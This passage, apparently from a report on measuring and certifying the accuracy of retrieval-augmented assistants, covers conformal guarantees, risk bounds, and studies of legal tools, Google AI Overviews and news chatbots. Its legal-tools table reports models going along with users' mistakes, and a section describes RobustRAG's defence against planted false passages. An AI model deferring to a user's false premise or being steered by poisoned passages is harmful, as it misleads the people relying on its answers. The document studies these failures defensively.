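The guarantee holds regardless of the retriever's quality. A poor retriever gives bad scores to many of the right passages, which raises the threshold, so the generator receives more passages.

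The 95% is an average over possible calibration sets. With 99 questions, the threshold from an unlucky set could work for only about 91% of later questions, and one from a lucky set could work for 98%. A stricter version, called a PAC guarantee, raises the threshold so that it works for at least 95% of later questions with a stated confidence.

It is also an average over questions. The retriever could find the right passage for only 60% of questions about kidney failure but 97% of all others. If kidney failure questions make up 5% of the total, the overall rate is still just above 95%.

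### From the right passage to the right answer

*TRAQ* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2023) combines a guarantee of this kind for the retriever with one for the generator. The system collects every passage that meets the retriever's threshold. For each passage, the language model writes 30 answers, and the system groups those that mean the same thing. If 24 of the 30 answers give 700 mg, that group has a confidence of 0.8. The system uses a second threshold, calibrated on questions for which the model had the right passage, to decide which groups to keep. It then merges the groups from all the passages into one set of answers.

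The right answer can be missing from this set only if the retriever left out the right passage, or if the model had that passage and the right answer still fell short of the second threshold. If these failures have probabilities of at most α<sub>R</sub> and α<sub>G</sub>, then

$$P(\text{right answer in the set})\ge 1-\alpha_R-\alpha_G$$

If the guarantees for the retriever and the generator each hold with 95% probability, both hold together with at least 90% probability. This is the formal version of using recall as evidence for truthfulness. A guarantee about retrieval supports a guarantee about answers only when combined with a separate guarantee for the generator.

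Adding the failure rates, as in the earlier bound on false answers, loosens the bound only slightly when the rates are low. Jenkins and Cardei (2026), in *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, measured this loosening in a related system. For each claim, the system returns one set of passages to support it and another to refute it. For the claim that fewer than 40,626 coronavirus cases had been confirmed by a certain date, the supporting set included a version of a Wikipedia paragraph with 40,625 cases, and the refuting set included a version with 40,627.

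If each set has a 95% guarantee, the theoretical probability of finding valid evidence on both sides is at least 90%, and the measured rate was 92.1%. If each has an 80% guarantee, the theoretical minimum is 60%, and the measured rate was 69.4%. Both measured rates were close to those expected if failures were independent.

### What a set of answers is worth

A nurse who receives the set {700 mg, 300 mg, 1,400 mg} has a guarantee that it probably contains the right dose, but doesn't know which dose that is. In an example from Li and colleagues, a system asked who played in *A Star Is Born* with Judy Garland returned Judy Garland, James Mason, Lady Gaga, Sid Luft and Danny Kaye. Only James Mason is correct, but the set meets the guarantee because it includes him.

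They tested the method on four question datasets, one of them biomedical. With GPT-3.5, the answer sets averaged between 5.9 and 12.6 different answers at a 90% target, and between 2.0 and 3.6 at a 50% target. They got these figures after searching for the best way to divide the permitted failures between the retriever and the generator, which shrank the answer sets by 16.2% on average at the higher targets.

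An operator might show nurses an answer only when it is the only one in the set. The 90% guarantee does not apply to those cases alone. If a fifth of questions get a single answer and all the failures fall among them, half of those answers are wrong, even though the guarantee still holds across all questions.

The guarantee also assumes that the right passage is among the 20 that the retriever considers and that a correct answer is among the 30 that the model writes. Li and colleagues tested only questions that met both conditions. If 10% of a hospital's questions did not meet them, the 90% guarantee would cover only the remaining questions, and the guarantee for all questions would be 81%. Li and colleagues suggest considering more passages and adding "I do not know" to the set when the model can't answer.

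Finally, they counted an answer as correct if its word overlap with the reference answer scored above 0.3. By that rule, "300 mg" would count as correct when the reference is "700 mg", because half of the words match. A hospital could replace the rule with a pharmacist's verdict without changing the mathematics.

### When later questions are not like the old ones

Exchangeability is hard to satisfy in a hospital. Nurses may start asking about a newly licensed drug, or a formulary change may change which passage correctly answers an old question. Retrieval can also break the assumption when the questions stay the same.

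Where the assumption holds, conformal methods can shorten a context while keeping a target share of the relevant snippets. *Principled Context Engineering for RAG* (Chakraborty, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used a conformal threshold to discard irrelevant snippets before they reached the generator. The filter kept at least the target share of relevant snippets on two test collections. With a 95% target on the NeuCLIR collection, it removed 22% of the context when an embedding model scored the snippets and 46.5% when GPT-4o scored them. A measure of the answers' factual quality rose slightly, from 0.69 to 0.72 and 0.71 respectively. Keeping the 30 best snippets for each question removed 30% of the context but retained only 76% of the relevant snippets.

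This guarantee covers only snippets that the search retrieved, so it does not protect against the search missing a kidney table. The relevance labels came from another language model, Llama 3.3 70B, and people reviewed 10% of them.

In *Towards Dependable Retrieval-Augmented Generation Using Factual Confidence Prediction*, Geissler, Carella and colleagues (2026) found that the assumption can depend on the retriever. The researchers, from a Fraunhofer institute and Volkswagen, calibrated a threshold on the correct passages that BM25 ranked in its top ten. This excludes correct passages ranked 11th or lower, so even if a retriever often misses the right passage, the calibration set contains only its successes.

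As a diagnostic, they measured the share of questions for which at least one retrieved passage met the threshold. With a 90% target, this share should be about 90%. It was between 89% and 98% on ten of their 13 data sets, but 83% on one about product manuals and 76% and 61% on two sets of financial questions. Removing the passages that failed the threshold made answers worse on all three. On the financial set with the 61% share, the proportion of answers that an automated judge found consistent fell from 65% to 50%. On a set of expert questions where retrieval worked well, the same filter raised that proportion from 53% to 59.5%.

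One formula in that paper presents the guarantee as the chance that a passage is correct if it meets the threshold, but the calibration limits the share of correct passages that the filter rejects. If ten of 100 passages are correct, a filter that keeps nine of them and 60 of the incorrect ones would meet a 90% target, although only 13% of the passages it kept would be correct.

A guarantee can also fail when the calibration data differ from the data the system is later used on, as probably happened to Jenkins and Cardei. They calibrated their system on 1,500 claims from FEVER, a fact-checking data set, and tested it on 1,500 others. The target was 90%, but the system found supporting evidence for only 83% of the claims that had any, and refuting evidence for only 81.5% of the claims that had any. Shuffling the claims before splitting them improved the result for supporting evidence, so the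 two batches had probably covered different kinds of Wikipedia pages. A hospital can't shuffle its questions like this, because it has to calibrate the system before the questions that matter arrive.

Setting a separate threshold for each group of pages raised the figure from 83% to 87%. The hospital could also set a separate threshold for kidney patients if it has enough calibration questions about them.

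A small test of a complete system went worse. The generator produced 194 claims, but the retriever had found no supporting passage for 176 of them, many of which were remarks about missing context. For 17 of the 18 claims with support, the system put a valid passage in the supporting set. But it labelled more than half of the unsupported claims as supported, and it never abstained on the 142 claims that had no evidence for or against them. The guarantee applies only to claims whose evidence the retriever has found, and even then it covers whether a valid passage is included, not whether the system's verdict is correct.

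### A limit on average risk

Nurses would normally see one answer instead of a set, so the hospital needs a limit on how often that answer is wrong. In *C-RAG*, Kang, Gürel and colleagues (2024) calculate such a limit for a system with three fixed settings: the number of retrieved examples, the number of answers the model generates, and how similar a new answer may be to earlier ones before the software rejects it.

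A risk function gives each output a number from 0 to 1. For the medicines assistant, it could be 0 for a right dose and 1 for a wrong one. The tester runs *N* calibration questions and calculates the average risk, R̂. With confidence 1 − δ, the true average risk is at most

$$\hat\alpha=\min\left\{h^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{N};\hat R\right),\;\Phi_{\text{bin}}^{-1}\!\left(\frac{\delta}{e};N,\hat R\right)\right\}$$

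$$h(a,b)=a\ln\frac{a}{b}+(1-a)\ln\frac{1-a}{1-b}$$

The function *h* measures how far apart two rates are, and its inverse gives the rate *b* above R̂ at which *h*(R̂, *b*) reaches ln(1/δ)/*N*. The other expression is the rate at which *N* questions would have only a δ/*e* chance of producing as few failures as the tester saw. Both are valid limits, so the tester uses the smaller.

Suppose the assistant gets 50 of 1,000 calibration questions wrong, an observed risk of 5%, and the hospital wants 95% confidence. In the first expression, ln(20)/1,000 is about 0.003, and *h*(0.05, *b*) reaches that value when *b* is about 6.9%. In the other, δ/*e* is about 1.8%, and a system with a true error rate of 6.6% would have a 1.8% chance of making 50 or fewer errors. The bound is the smaller of the two, about 6.6%. With the same observed risk, the bound would be about 12% for 100 questions and 5.5% for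 10,000.

The bound limits the average risk across answers, not the risk of any one answer. In this example, each answer is either right or wrong, so a bound of 6.6% means that up to 660 of every 10,000 answers could be wrong.

The bound also applies to settings the vendor chose before looking at the results. If the vendor tries several settings and reports the best, Kang and colleagues divide δ by the number tried. With 20 settings, the bound in the example rises from 6.6% to about 7.5%.

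The experiments used tasks such as turning data into sentences and writing a sentence around given concepts. They defined risk as one minus ROUGE-L, a score based on the longest sequence of words that an output shares with a reference text, so they measured overlap in wording rather than truth. Suppose the reference is "The maximum is 700 mg a day". The wrong answer "The maximum is 300 mg a day" shares six of its seven words and has a risk of about 0.14, while the correct answer "700 mg" has a risk of about 0.56. A hospital could therefore learn almost nothing about whether doses are correct from a low bound on this risk.

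When the system generates several answers, the bound covers the risk of the best one. It therefore applies to a reader who always picks the best answer, which a nurse who doesn't know the right dose can't do.

### What the theorem about retrieval assumes

Kang and colleagues also prove that, under certain conditions, retrieval lowers the bound with high probability. The theorem concerns a transformer (the type of neural network behind current language models) with a single layer, whereas real models have dozens. It treats each retrieved example as a single token. Several further conditions apply:

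- The retriever ranks examples with the same meaning as the query above others more reliably than chance, and its scores don't vary too much.
- The model gives at least some attention to those examples, and its predictions without retrieval are already better than random.
- The collection is large enough to contain many examples of even the rarest kind of answer.
- The system retrieves enough examples, with the minimum depending on how much attention the model gives to relevant ones.

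For a very large collection, the retriever contributes 25/(16 × the number of retrieved examples) to the failure probability. This is about 8% with 20 examples but more than 100% with one, so the theorem gives no guarantee for a question that the system answers from a single passage.

The theorem assumes that the retrieved items are solved examples with correct answers, so it does not cover a formulary with a wrong dose in the kidney table. In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the bound fell as the system retrieved more examples, with all four retrievers. This supports the theorem's conclusion for the tasks tested, but not for questions whose answers depend on one passage being true.

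### Removing claims until the target is met

If one of ten claims in the assistant's reply is doubtful, the system could remove it and keep the rest. Conformal factuality, which Mohri and Hashimoto introduced in 2024, uses a calibration set to determine how strictly to filter claims. Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, applied it to systems that search up to three times, using the results of each search to write the next query.

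The software splits each answer into claims and gives each claim a high score if a retrieved document resembles both the question and the claim. For each calibration answer, it finds the lowest threshold at which removing the lower-scoring claims leaves only supported ones. It then picks one of these thresholds that is high enough to meet the target. With a 95% target, at least 95% of later answers should contain only supported claims after filtering.

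They tested two models on three sets of questions. Without filtering, between 56% and 76% of answers were fully supported. Filtering with a 95% target raised this to between 95.8% and 97.2%. But an answer with no claims left counts as fully supported, and the filter removed every claim from between 49% and 90% of the answers. The table shows the results for GPT-4o-mini on two of the sets.

| Questions | Target | Answers with any claim left | Claims kept | Fully supported, of the answers left |
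|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 80% | 65% | 45% | 70% |
| Natural Questions | 90% | 32% | 20% | 74% |
| Natural Questions | 95% | 10% | 4% | 72% |
| TriviaQA | 80% | 93% | 81% | 81% |
| TriviaQA | 90% | 78% | 60% | 90% |
| TriviaQA | 95% | 48% | 31% | 95% |

On Natural Questions, raising the target removed nearly all the content without making the remaining answers more reliable. A user who received an answer at the 95% setting had a 28% chance of getting at least one unsupported claim. On TriviaQA, the stricter setting improved the remaining answers, but more than half of the replies were empty.

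The scoring method probably accounts for much of the lost content. A claim that the maximum dose is 300 mg resembles the question and the retrieved passages about as closely as a claim that it is 700 mg. A filter that relies on resemblance can't reliably remove one and keep the other, so it has to remove both. A score that separated true claims from false ones would let the hospital keep more content while meeting the same target.

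Each set had only 60 questions, which Rehman and Yeh split into equal calibration and test halves in 100 different ways. With 30 calibration questions and a 95% target, *k* is 30, so the threshold is the highest calibration score, and a single odd answer can determine it. The model that wrote the answers also judged whether the claims had support, so any errors it made in judging affect the rates.

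### Certifying only the answers that nurses see

C-RAG's bound covers every answer the system gives. A hospital that withholds doubtful answers would prefer a bound on the selective risk, the error rate among the answers it releases. *Private Anytime Selective-Risk Certification for Federated Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Akter, Shihab and Sharma, 2026) provides such a bound for several organizations that want to calibrate a system together without sharing their records.

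Let *A* be 1 if the system accepts an answer and 0 if it abstains, let ℓ be the loss (1 for an answer with an unsupported claim, for instance), and let *r* be the target. The selective risk is at most *r* exactly when

$$\mathbb{E}\big[A(\ell-r)\big]\le 0$$

With a 10% target, each accepted bad answer adds 0.9 to the sum and each accepted good one subtracts 0.1, so the system needs at least nine good answers for every bad one. The method issues a certificate only if it can show this with enough confidence and also show that the system accepts at least 5% of answers. Otherwise the system abstains on everything. The bound holds for all thresholds and times at once, so the organizations can check the results as often as they like and stop when they choose.

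In the main tests, the bounds were never violated, but the method could rarely certify anything. Akter and colleagues had set a 10% target in advance as the main one, and it never produced a certificate. A 20% target also produced none on RAGTruth, a collection of model answers with marked errors. On HaluEval, another collection, the 20% target produced a certificate in all 200 trials when the organizations added no noise for privacy, but in only 11 of 200 with moderate privacy protection.

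Even the successful certificates on HaluEval covered a system that accepted only 14% of answers. On separate test questions, it accepted about 45 answers, of which about 5 (10.5%) were bad. That rate is below the target, but its 95% interval runs from 3.7% to 24.1%. The calibration also drew its roughly 19,000 records from only 480 distinct answers, each used about 40 times. The certificate assumes those 480 answers are the whole population, a much weaker basis than 19,000 different answers.

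Whether a certificate succeeded depended on the score used to decide which answers to accept. One score compared an answer's probability with and without the retrieved evidence. A high value shows that the evidence influenced the answer, but the answer could still be wrong. No score did best on every data set, so a vendor can't assume that a score that worked elsewhere will work in a hospital.

The number of questions needed for a selective certificate grows quickly as the target gets stricter. The hospital needs 600 accepted answers without an error to show, by the rule of three, that at most 0.5% of accepted answers are false. If the assistant accepts 14% of questions, that takes about 4,300 questions. Choosing among thresholds or looking at the results early would require more.

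### A guarantee against a few corrupted passages

The methods so far limit how often a system fails on questions like those in the calibration set. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (2024) describes RobustRAG, a defence with a worst-case guarantee for individual questions. The guarantee holds when somebody has put false text into a few of the retrieved passages, whatever that text contains.

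An ordinary generator reads all the passages together, so one corrupted passage can affect the whole answer. RobustRAG divides the passages into separate groups, has the language model respond to each group separately, and combines the responses. A corrupted passage can change only the response from its own group.

The simplest way to combine the responses is a vote. Suppose the assistant retrieves ten passages and responds to each separately. Seven responses give 700 mg, two give 300 mg, and one is "I don't know". Each corrupted passage can at most move one vote from the leading answer to the runner-up. If the leader has *v*<sub>1</sub> votes and the runner-up *v*<sub>2</sub>, then *c* corrupted passages can't change the result as long as

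$$v_1-v_2>2c$$

Here the lead is five votes, so two corrupted passages would leave 700 mg ahead by five votes to four, but three could reverse the result.

Voting is harder when the responses are free text. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* gives the example of "Mount Everest", "Sagarmatha" and "Everest is the highest", which are all valid responses to a question about the highest mountain. The software has to count these as the same answer without giving a corrupted response a new way to influence the result. The paper proposes two aggregation methods for this.

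A tester can summarize such a defence by its certified accuracy, the share of test questions that the system is guaranteed to answer correctly despite any corruption of up to *c* passages. Suppose the assistant answers 80 of 100 test questions correctly with clean passages, and the right answer leads by more than two votes on 60 of them. Its certified accuracy against one corrupted passage is then 60%. The system might still answer the other 20 of those 80 questions correctly with a corrupted passage, but the tester can't be sure. The 60% covers only these 100 test questions, so applying it to later ones requires a sampling argument like the others in this section.

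The vote helps only if several passages independently contain the answer. A formulary may have just one table of gabapentin doses for patients with failing kidneys. The 700 mg dose would then get one vote, the other nine responses might be "I don't know", and a single corrupted passage could tie or win. Separate responses also make it hard to combine facts from different passages. Larger groups help with that, but leave fewer groups to outvote a corrupted one.

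If most retrieved passages repeat the same error, that error wins the vote. RobustRAG can therefore reduce the damage from a few planted or mistaken passages that a data audit missed, but it can't replace the audit.

### One bound or several

A hospital can bound the rate of false answers by grading finished answers, as with C-RAG, or by adding up limits on the error rates of the system's parts, as with TRAQ. Suppose a pharmacist takes the second approach, examines 600 random questions, and finds that the assistant answered 6 without the necessary evidence, relied on a wrong entry for none, and departed from a correct entry on 18. The 95% upper limits on these three rates are 2.0%, 0.5% and 4.4%, which add up to 6.9%.

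The hospital can claim only 85% confidence in that total, because each of the three limits has a 5% chance of being too low, and the chance that at least one is too low can be as high as 15%. To reach 95%, the pharmacist has to calculate each limit with about 98.3% confidence, which raises the total to about 8%.

Suppose she grades the answers to the same 600 questions and finds 20 that are false. Four of the 24 questions with a failure had correct answers anyway, for example because the assistant guessed the dose correctly. The 95% upper limit on the rate of false answers is 4.8%. This end-to-end bound is tighter because it counts lucky guesses as correct and needs only one confidence statement.

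The hospital needs the component results to decide what to fix, because the total of 20 false answers doesn't identify the cause. In 18 of the 24 failures, the search had already given the assistant a correct entry. A better search would not fix those 18, so the hospital should look first at the language model or at how the formulary lays out its tables.

The pharmacist can get most of both benefits if she measures everything on the same questions. She counts the 24 questions with any failure and calculates one limit, 5.6% with 95% confidence, and she still has the breakdown by cause. She can't do this when the vendor supplies the recall figure, an auditor supplies the data accuracy and the hospital tests only the generator. The permitted 5% chance of error then has to be split across three separate certificates, which must all apply to the same questions and the same version of the system.

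## Studies of systems in use, and accuracy claims made for them

Outsiders who test a commercial product usually can't inspect its internals. They enter questions and grade the answers, so their results apply to the whole system as customers use it. Some products also list the documents they retrieved, which gives testers some evidence of what caused an error.

### Legal tools sold as free of hallucination

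Legal research assistants are the closest real example of an assistant with certified data. LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters, which owns Westlaw, have long dominated the American market for searchable collections of statutes and court decisions. In late 2023, both companies launched assistants that answer questions from these collections. LexisNexis advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations", and Thomson Reuters claimed that its assistant avoided hallucinations by relying on Westlaw's trusted content.

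In *Hallucination-Free?*, Magesh, Surani and colleagues tested three of these tools in the spring of 2024. They publicly registered their 202 questions before the test, so they couldn't pick questions after seeing which ones the tools got wrong. Eighty were general legal questions, 70 concerned law that had changed or that differs between courts, 30 asked for simple facts such as who wrote an opinion, and 22 contained a false premise.

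The researchers graded every answer by hand. An answer counted as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or cited a source that did not support it. It counted as accurate if it was correct and had valid sources, and incomplete if the tool declined to answer or left out the sources. Another grader marked 48 of the answers without seeing the first marks and agreed with them 85% of the time.

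| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 17% |

GPT-4, which answered without retrieving documents, hallucinated more often than any of the legal research tools. Ask Practical Law AI matched Lexis+ AI in the last column only because it rarely gave a complete answer. It searched articles by Thomson Reuters' own lawyers, not court decisions. Excluding incomplete answers, it hallucinated almost half the time, compared with about a fifth for Lexis+ AI. Westlaw's tool wrote the longest answers, averaging 350 words compared with 219 for Lexis+ AI, so each answer had more room for an error.

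Magesh and colleagues deliberately chose difficult questions, and they don't present 17–33% as the hallucination rate a practising lawyer would see. Their results still refute the advertisements that claimed no hallucinations, since one counterexample is enough. The figures are now out of date, because LexisNexis had already released a second version of its tool before the paper's June 2024 edition came out.

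Thomson Reuters refused three requests for access to Westlaw's assistant and granted it only after the first results were public. When LexisNexis released its second version, it made the much narrower claim that its promise was "not perfection, but that all linked legal citations are hallucination-free". When someone asked Lexis+ AI for notable opinions by Judge Luther A. Wilgarten, who is fictional, it linked to a real case that another judge had decided. This answer arguably kept the promise because the link worked.

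### Which part of the legal tools failed

Magesh and colleagues compared each hallucinated answer with the documents the tool had retrieved and looked for likely causes. Some answers had several causes, so some columns add up to more than 100%.

| Contributing cause | Lexis+ AI | Westlaw | Practical Law |
|---|---|---|---|
| The search missed the best sources | 47% | 20% | 34% |
| The source did not apply to the question | 38% | 23% | 34% |
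| The model reasoned badly | 28% | 61% | 49% |
| The model went along with the user's mistake | 6% | 0% | 3% |

Retrieval was the most common cause of errors in Lexis+ AI. When asked about the "moral wrong doctrine", which concerns mistakes of fact in criminal cases, it used a source that defined moral turpitude, an unrelated legal term. This is the same kind of near miss as the Horizant table.

Westlaw's main problem was the generator. The search results often looked relevant, but the model misinterpreted them. One answer stated that a court had recognized players' ownership of the content they made in the game *Second Life*, but the cited passage described a statement by the company that a player was suing. Several other answers gave the opposite of what the court had decided.

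The inapplicable sources in this test are the closest thing to errors in the corpus, but a data audit would probably have passed them. Lexis+ AI described a rule from the case *Arturo D.* as current law and cited the decision that had overturned it. Both decisions are genuine, and the database presumably held correct copies. A legal collection also has to keep overturned decisions, because lawyers need to read them. To bound the rate of wrong sources, an auditor would have to certify both the text of each decision and the label that marks it as valid or overturned. A tester would then have to check that the assistant uses the label.

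Westlaw puts a red flag on decisions that are no longer good law. Magesh and colleagues noticed that its assistant sometimes relied on such a decision without citing it. They suspect that the software adds citations after writing the answer and leaves out the flagged ones. If they are right, a feature meant to keep bad law out of the citations also hid the evidence that an answer relied on bad law.

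The split between causes is partly a judgement, because the researchers could see which documents a tool had retrieved but not which excerpts the model received. If the model never received the paragraph overturning *Arturo D.*, the error occurred because the system left that paragraph out of the context, not because the model misread it.

A medical test would need at least this much detail to be useful to the hospital. Hambrick and colleagues' comparison of antibiotic doses did not provide it.

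### What Oumi's percentages count

Google's AI Overviews draw on the open web, where nobody has audited the sources. Oumi, whose test was described earlier, ran its questions twice at the request of the New York Times, which reported that each round covered 4,326 searches. The overviews answered correctly 85% of the time in October 2025, when the hardest questions went to Gemini 2, and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved to Gemini 3. Over the same months, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%.

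The last two figures are shares of the correct answers. Sims, in *Google's AI search is producing millions of wrong answers every day*, gives them as shares of all searches, which is an easy mistake to make. Multiplying them by the accuracy figures puts everything on the same base:

| Overviews | October 2025 | February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and fully supported | 54% | 40% |
| Correct but not fully supported | 31% | 51% |
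| Wrong | 15% | 9% |

So wrong answers became rarer, but so did answers that a reader could confirm from the links.

Oumi judged overviews from only some of the 4,326 searches. Webb explains that it analysed an overview only if every citation pointed to a specific piece of text that its software could find. The overviews it dropped may have been better or worse than those it kept. Oumi also checked the truth of only the fact that the question asked for, so an overview that gave the right year but added a false detail still counted as correct.

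Google objects that the test set contains errors. Webb replies that Gemini models' scores on it are within about 3% of their scores on Google's corrected version, which seems a fair answer. Google's other objection, that the questions don't resemble real searches, is stronger, since the set consists of deliberately challenging factual questions.

### A test on trending searches

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews* (2026), Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery ran 55,393 trending queries over 40 days in March and April 2026 and collected 7,583 overviews. They used a language model, Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each claim with the text of the cited pages.

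The cited pages supported 89% of the claims. For 7%, no cited page mentioned the claim, and for 4%, a page contradicted it or the pages disagreed with each other. Petrova (2026), in *Over 10 percent of factual claims in Google’s AI search summaries*, reported the combined 11% as about one claim in nine. For example, an overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but according to a cited page, the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

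Like Oumi's second measure, this one concerns support and not truth.

The 11% figure is probably too high. The software did not read posts on sites such as Reddit, YouTube and Facebook, which the overviews often cite. If those posts supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the share of unsupported claims would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts probably raised the figure too, because the cited page had often changed by the time the researchers saved it. The researchers regard 11% as an upper limit, according to the university's own account (WashU, 2026).

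It isn't a strict one, though. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts, 20 for each of its five labels, and found two mistakes. In both, the model had been too generous. That is 5% of the 40 "supported" verdicts they checked, but the sample is so small that the true rate could be several times higher or lower. If 5% of all the claims marked as supported had no support, the total share of unsupported claims would be about 15%. Some of those mistakes may only concern how explicit the support was, in which case they would not matter here.

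Xu and colleagues also found that the sites cited in overviews were more credible on average than those on the ordinary first page of results (0.73 against 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1). However, the credibility of an overview's sources had almost no relationship to how well they supported its claims (a correlation of 0.045). Better sources reduce the risk of repeating a falsehood, but they don't seem to stop the generator from adding claims the sources don't contain, and the same limit would likely apply to a hospital system that draws on a certified formulary.

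The New York Times article multiplies Oumi's error rate by Google's 5 trillion searches a year and gets tens of millions of wrong answers an hour, a figure that many newspapers repeated. The calculation assumes that every search produces an overview, but only 13.7% of the trending searches in the study did. If that share held for all searches, a 9% error rate would mean about 7 million wrong answers an hour instead of about 50 million. Even the lower figure is doubtful, because it applies an error rate from hard test questions to a mix of searches in which half are about sports.

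### How accuracy can rise while support falls

In Oumi's test, Google's overviews became both more accurate and harder to verify. This could happen in at least three ways.

A newer model usually retains more facts from its training. It can correctly state the year a museum opened even if the pages it retrieved are vague about the date, and still cite those pages. A smaller share of its correct answers therefore comes from the retrieved pages, even though the pages are no worse than before.

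Longer answers have a similar effect. An overview that makes more claims is less likely to have support for all of them, even if it answers the user's question just as well.

The measurement may also explain part of the change. If Gemini 3 used more text that Google did not cite, Oumi would have counted more true and well-sourced claims as unsupported. Oumi's results can't separate these explanations. Webb mentions that others have found more hallucination in models that reason before answering, but only suggests that something similar may be happening.

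Support can also stay high while the answers are false. *Google Lens’s AI overviews shared misleading information about images*, by the fact-checking charity Full Fact, reports four cases in which a search with an image from a misleading social media clip produced an overview that repeated the false claim posted with the clip. Google replied that the overviews were not at fault, because the visual search had supplied posts containing the false information. In terms of the bound, Google attributed the errors to P(source wrong) rather than P(departs). That distinction helps an engineer decide what to fix, but the user gets a false answer in either case.

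When a vendor upgrades the language model in a hospital's assistant and reports only that accuracy has risen, nurses may be able to confirm fewer of the assistant's answers than before. The hospital needs to know both the accuracy and the share of answers nurses can confirm, measured on the same questions before and after the upgrade.

### Assistants answering questions about the news

In March 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University tested whether eight AI search tools could identify news articles. The researchers took ten articles from each of 20 publishers, gave each tool an excerpt from every article, and asked for the headline, publisher, date and web address. More than 60% of the 1,600 answers were wrong.

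Columbia Journalism Review, which published the test, reports that the tools invented links and cited copies on other sites instead of the original articles. Paid versions gave more confident wrong answers than free ones. Some publishers had sold the AI companies access to their articles, but this did not guarantee accurate citations. xAI, OpenAI, Google and Perplexity did not immediately respond when Fortune (2025) asked about the results.

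The test measured whether a tool could find and name a known text. The results might not reflect how accurately a tool summarizes the day's news.

In a study from October 2025, the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters, and the BBC tested ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity with questions about current events. According to heise online's *European Broadcasting Union*, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries asked 30 core questions in 14 languages. Journalists judged more than 3,000 answers and found at least one significant problem in 45% of them, and a problem of any size in 81%.

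The journalists found serious sourcing problems in 31% of the answers and major inaccuracies in 20%. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, more than twice the rate of any other assistant, which beSpacific's *Largest Study of Its Kind Shows AI Assistants Misrepresent News Content* attributes mostly to poor sourcing. Quoting the 45% as the share of false answers overstates the errors by a factor of at least two.

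The judges were professional journalists, so they knew their subject. But their employers compete with these assistants for audiences and are pressing regulators to act against the companies that make them (EBU, 2025). What counts as "significant" is a matter of opinion, and a stricter reading would suit the broadcasters.

The study followed a BBC round from February 2025, and the BBC's own results improved somewhat between the two. The EBU has been looking for ways to repeat the research regularly. Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) reports that the EBU was still citing the October 2025 figures at a United Nations event in July 2026. Those figures describe assistants that are now a year old.

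In a newer test with a different design, Full Fact asked Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, DeepSeek and Grok the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks from mid-July 2026. *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a report by the Turkish broadcaster TRT Haber, describes the answers as usually correct. The chatbots also resisted well-known false claims.

Their errors were mostly about facts that had changed. On 15 September, DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as Britain's prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. Gemini and Claude sometimes gave £8.86 as the weekly allowance for asylum seekers, which had been out of date since June 2025. Several models answered a question about England's last major football trophy correctly on some days and wrongly on others. These are the same kinds of error as in the metformin entry, but an outsider can't tell whether a model found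 an old page or answered from its training.

One error did not come from old data. When asked how many people had arrived in Britain by small boat in the first half of 2026, Gemini subtracted July's 2,316 arrivals from a total of 14,526 and answered 12,210. The subtraction was right, but the total ran to 1 August, so the answer included an extra day. Both figures were correct, and neither an audit of the data nor a test of the retriever would have caught the mistake.

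Asking five chatbots the same 22 questions every day for ten weeks produces about 7,700 answers. This repetition is very good for measuring how much answers vary from day to day, but it adds little to an estimate of how often a chatbot is wrong about other subjects.

### Why the figures cannot be ranked

The table shows why these results don't support ranking the legal tools below Google and above the news assistants.

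| Test | Questions | What was counted | Judge | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal tools, 2024 | 202 difficult legal questions | Answers with a false statement or a bad citation | Legal experts | 17–33% |
| AI Overviews, February 2026 | Challenging factual questions | Overviews with the wrong answer | Language model | 9% |
| AI Overviews, March–April 2026 | Trending searches | Claims without support | Language model | 11% |
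| News excerpts, 2025 | Excerpts to identify | Answers that were wrong | Researchers | Over 60% |
| News assistants, 2025 | 30 core news questions | Answers with a significant problem | Journalists | 45% |

Counting whole answers instead of individual claims can greatly change the result. Xu and colleagues found that 11% of claims lacked support, but 58.1% of the overviews contained at least one unsupported claim. The legal researchers counted whole answers, so their figures are more comparable to the 58.1%.

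In both studies of AI Overviews, the cited text fully supported about 40% of overviews, although it supported 67% of individual claims in Oumi's test and 89% in the study of trending searches. Oumi's overviews had about three claims each, while those in the other study had about 13 and so had more chances to include an unsupported one. If the claims in the longer overviews had been supported or unsupported independently of one another, only about 22% of those overviews would have been fully supported, so the unsupported claims must have clustered in some of them.

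The studies also used different rules to decide whether a source supported a claim. Oumi compared each claim with the passage the citation pointed to, while Xu and colleagues used everything they could extract from the page. A claim supported only by text two paragraphs below the cited passage would fail Oumi's test but pass the other.

Comparisons within one study are much more reliable than comparisons across studies. The same graders scored all three legal tools on the same questions, so the difference between 17% and 33% probably reflects the tools, although Westlaw's was tested about a month after the others. A hospital choosing between two assistants would learn more from putting 200 of its own questions to both in the same week than from any figure in the table.

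### What regulators have required of accuracy claims

Companies advertise figures like these, and American regulators have taken action over some of them. In April 2025, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the law against deceptive advertising, brought a case against Workado. The company sold a tool meant to detect AI-written text, rather than a retrieval system, and advertised the tool as 98% accurate.

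The FTC alleged that independent tests of Workado's detector had found 53% accuracy on general text, little better than chance. Workado had told customers that the detector was trained on a wide range of material, including blog posts and Wikipedia entries, but according to the FTC, its developers had trained it to classify academic writing.

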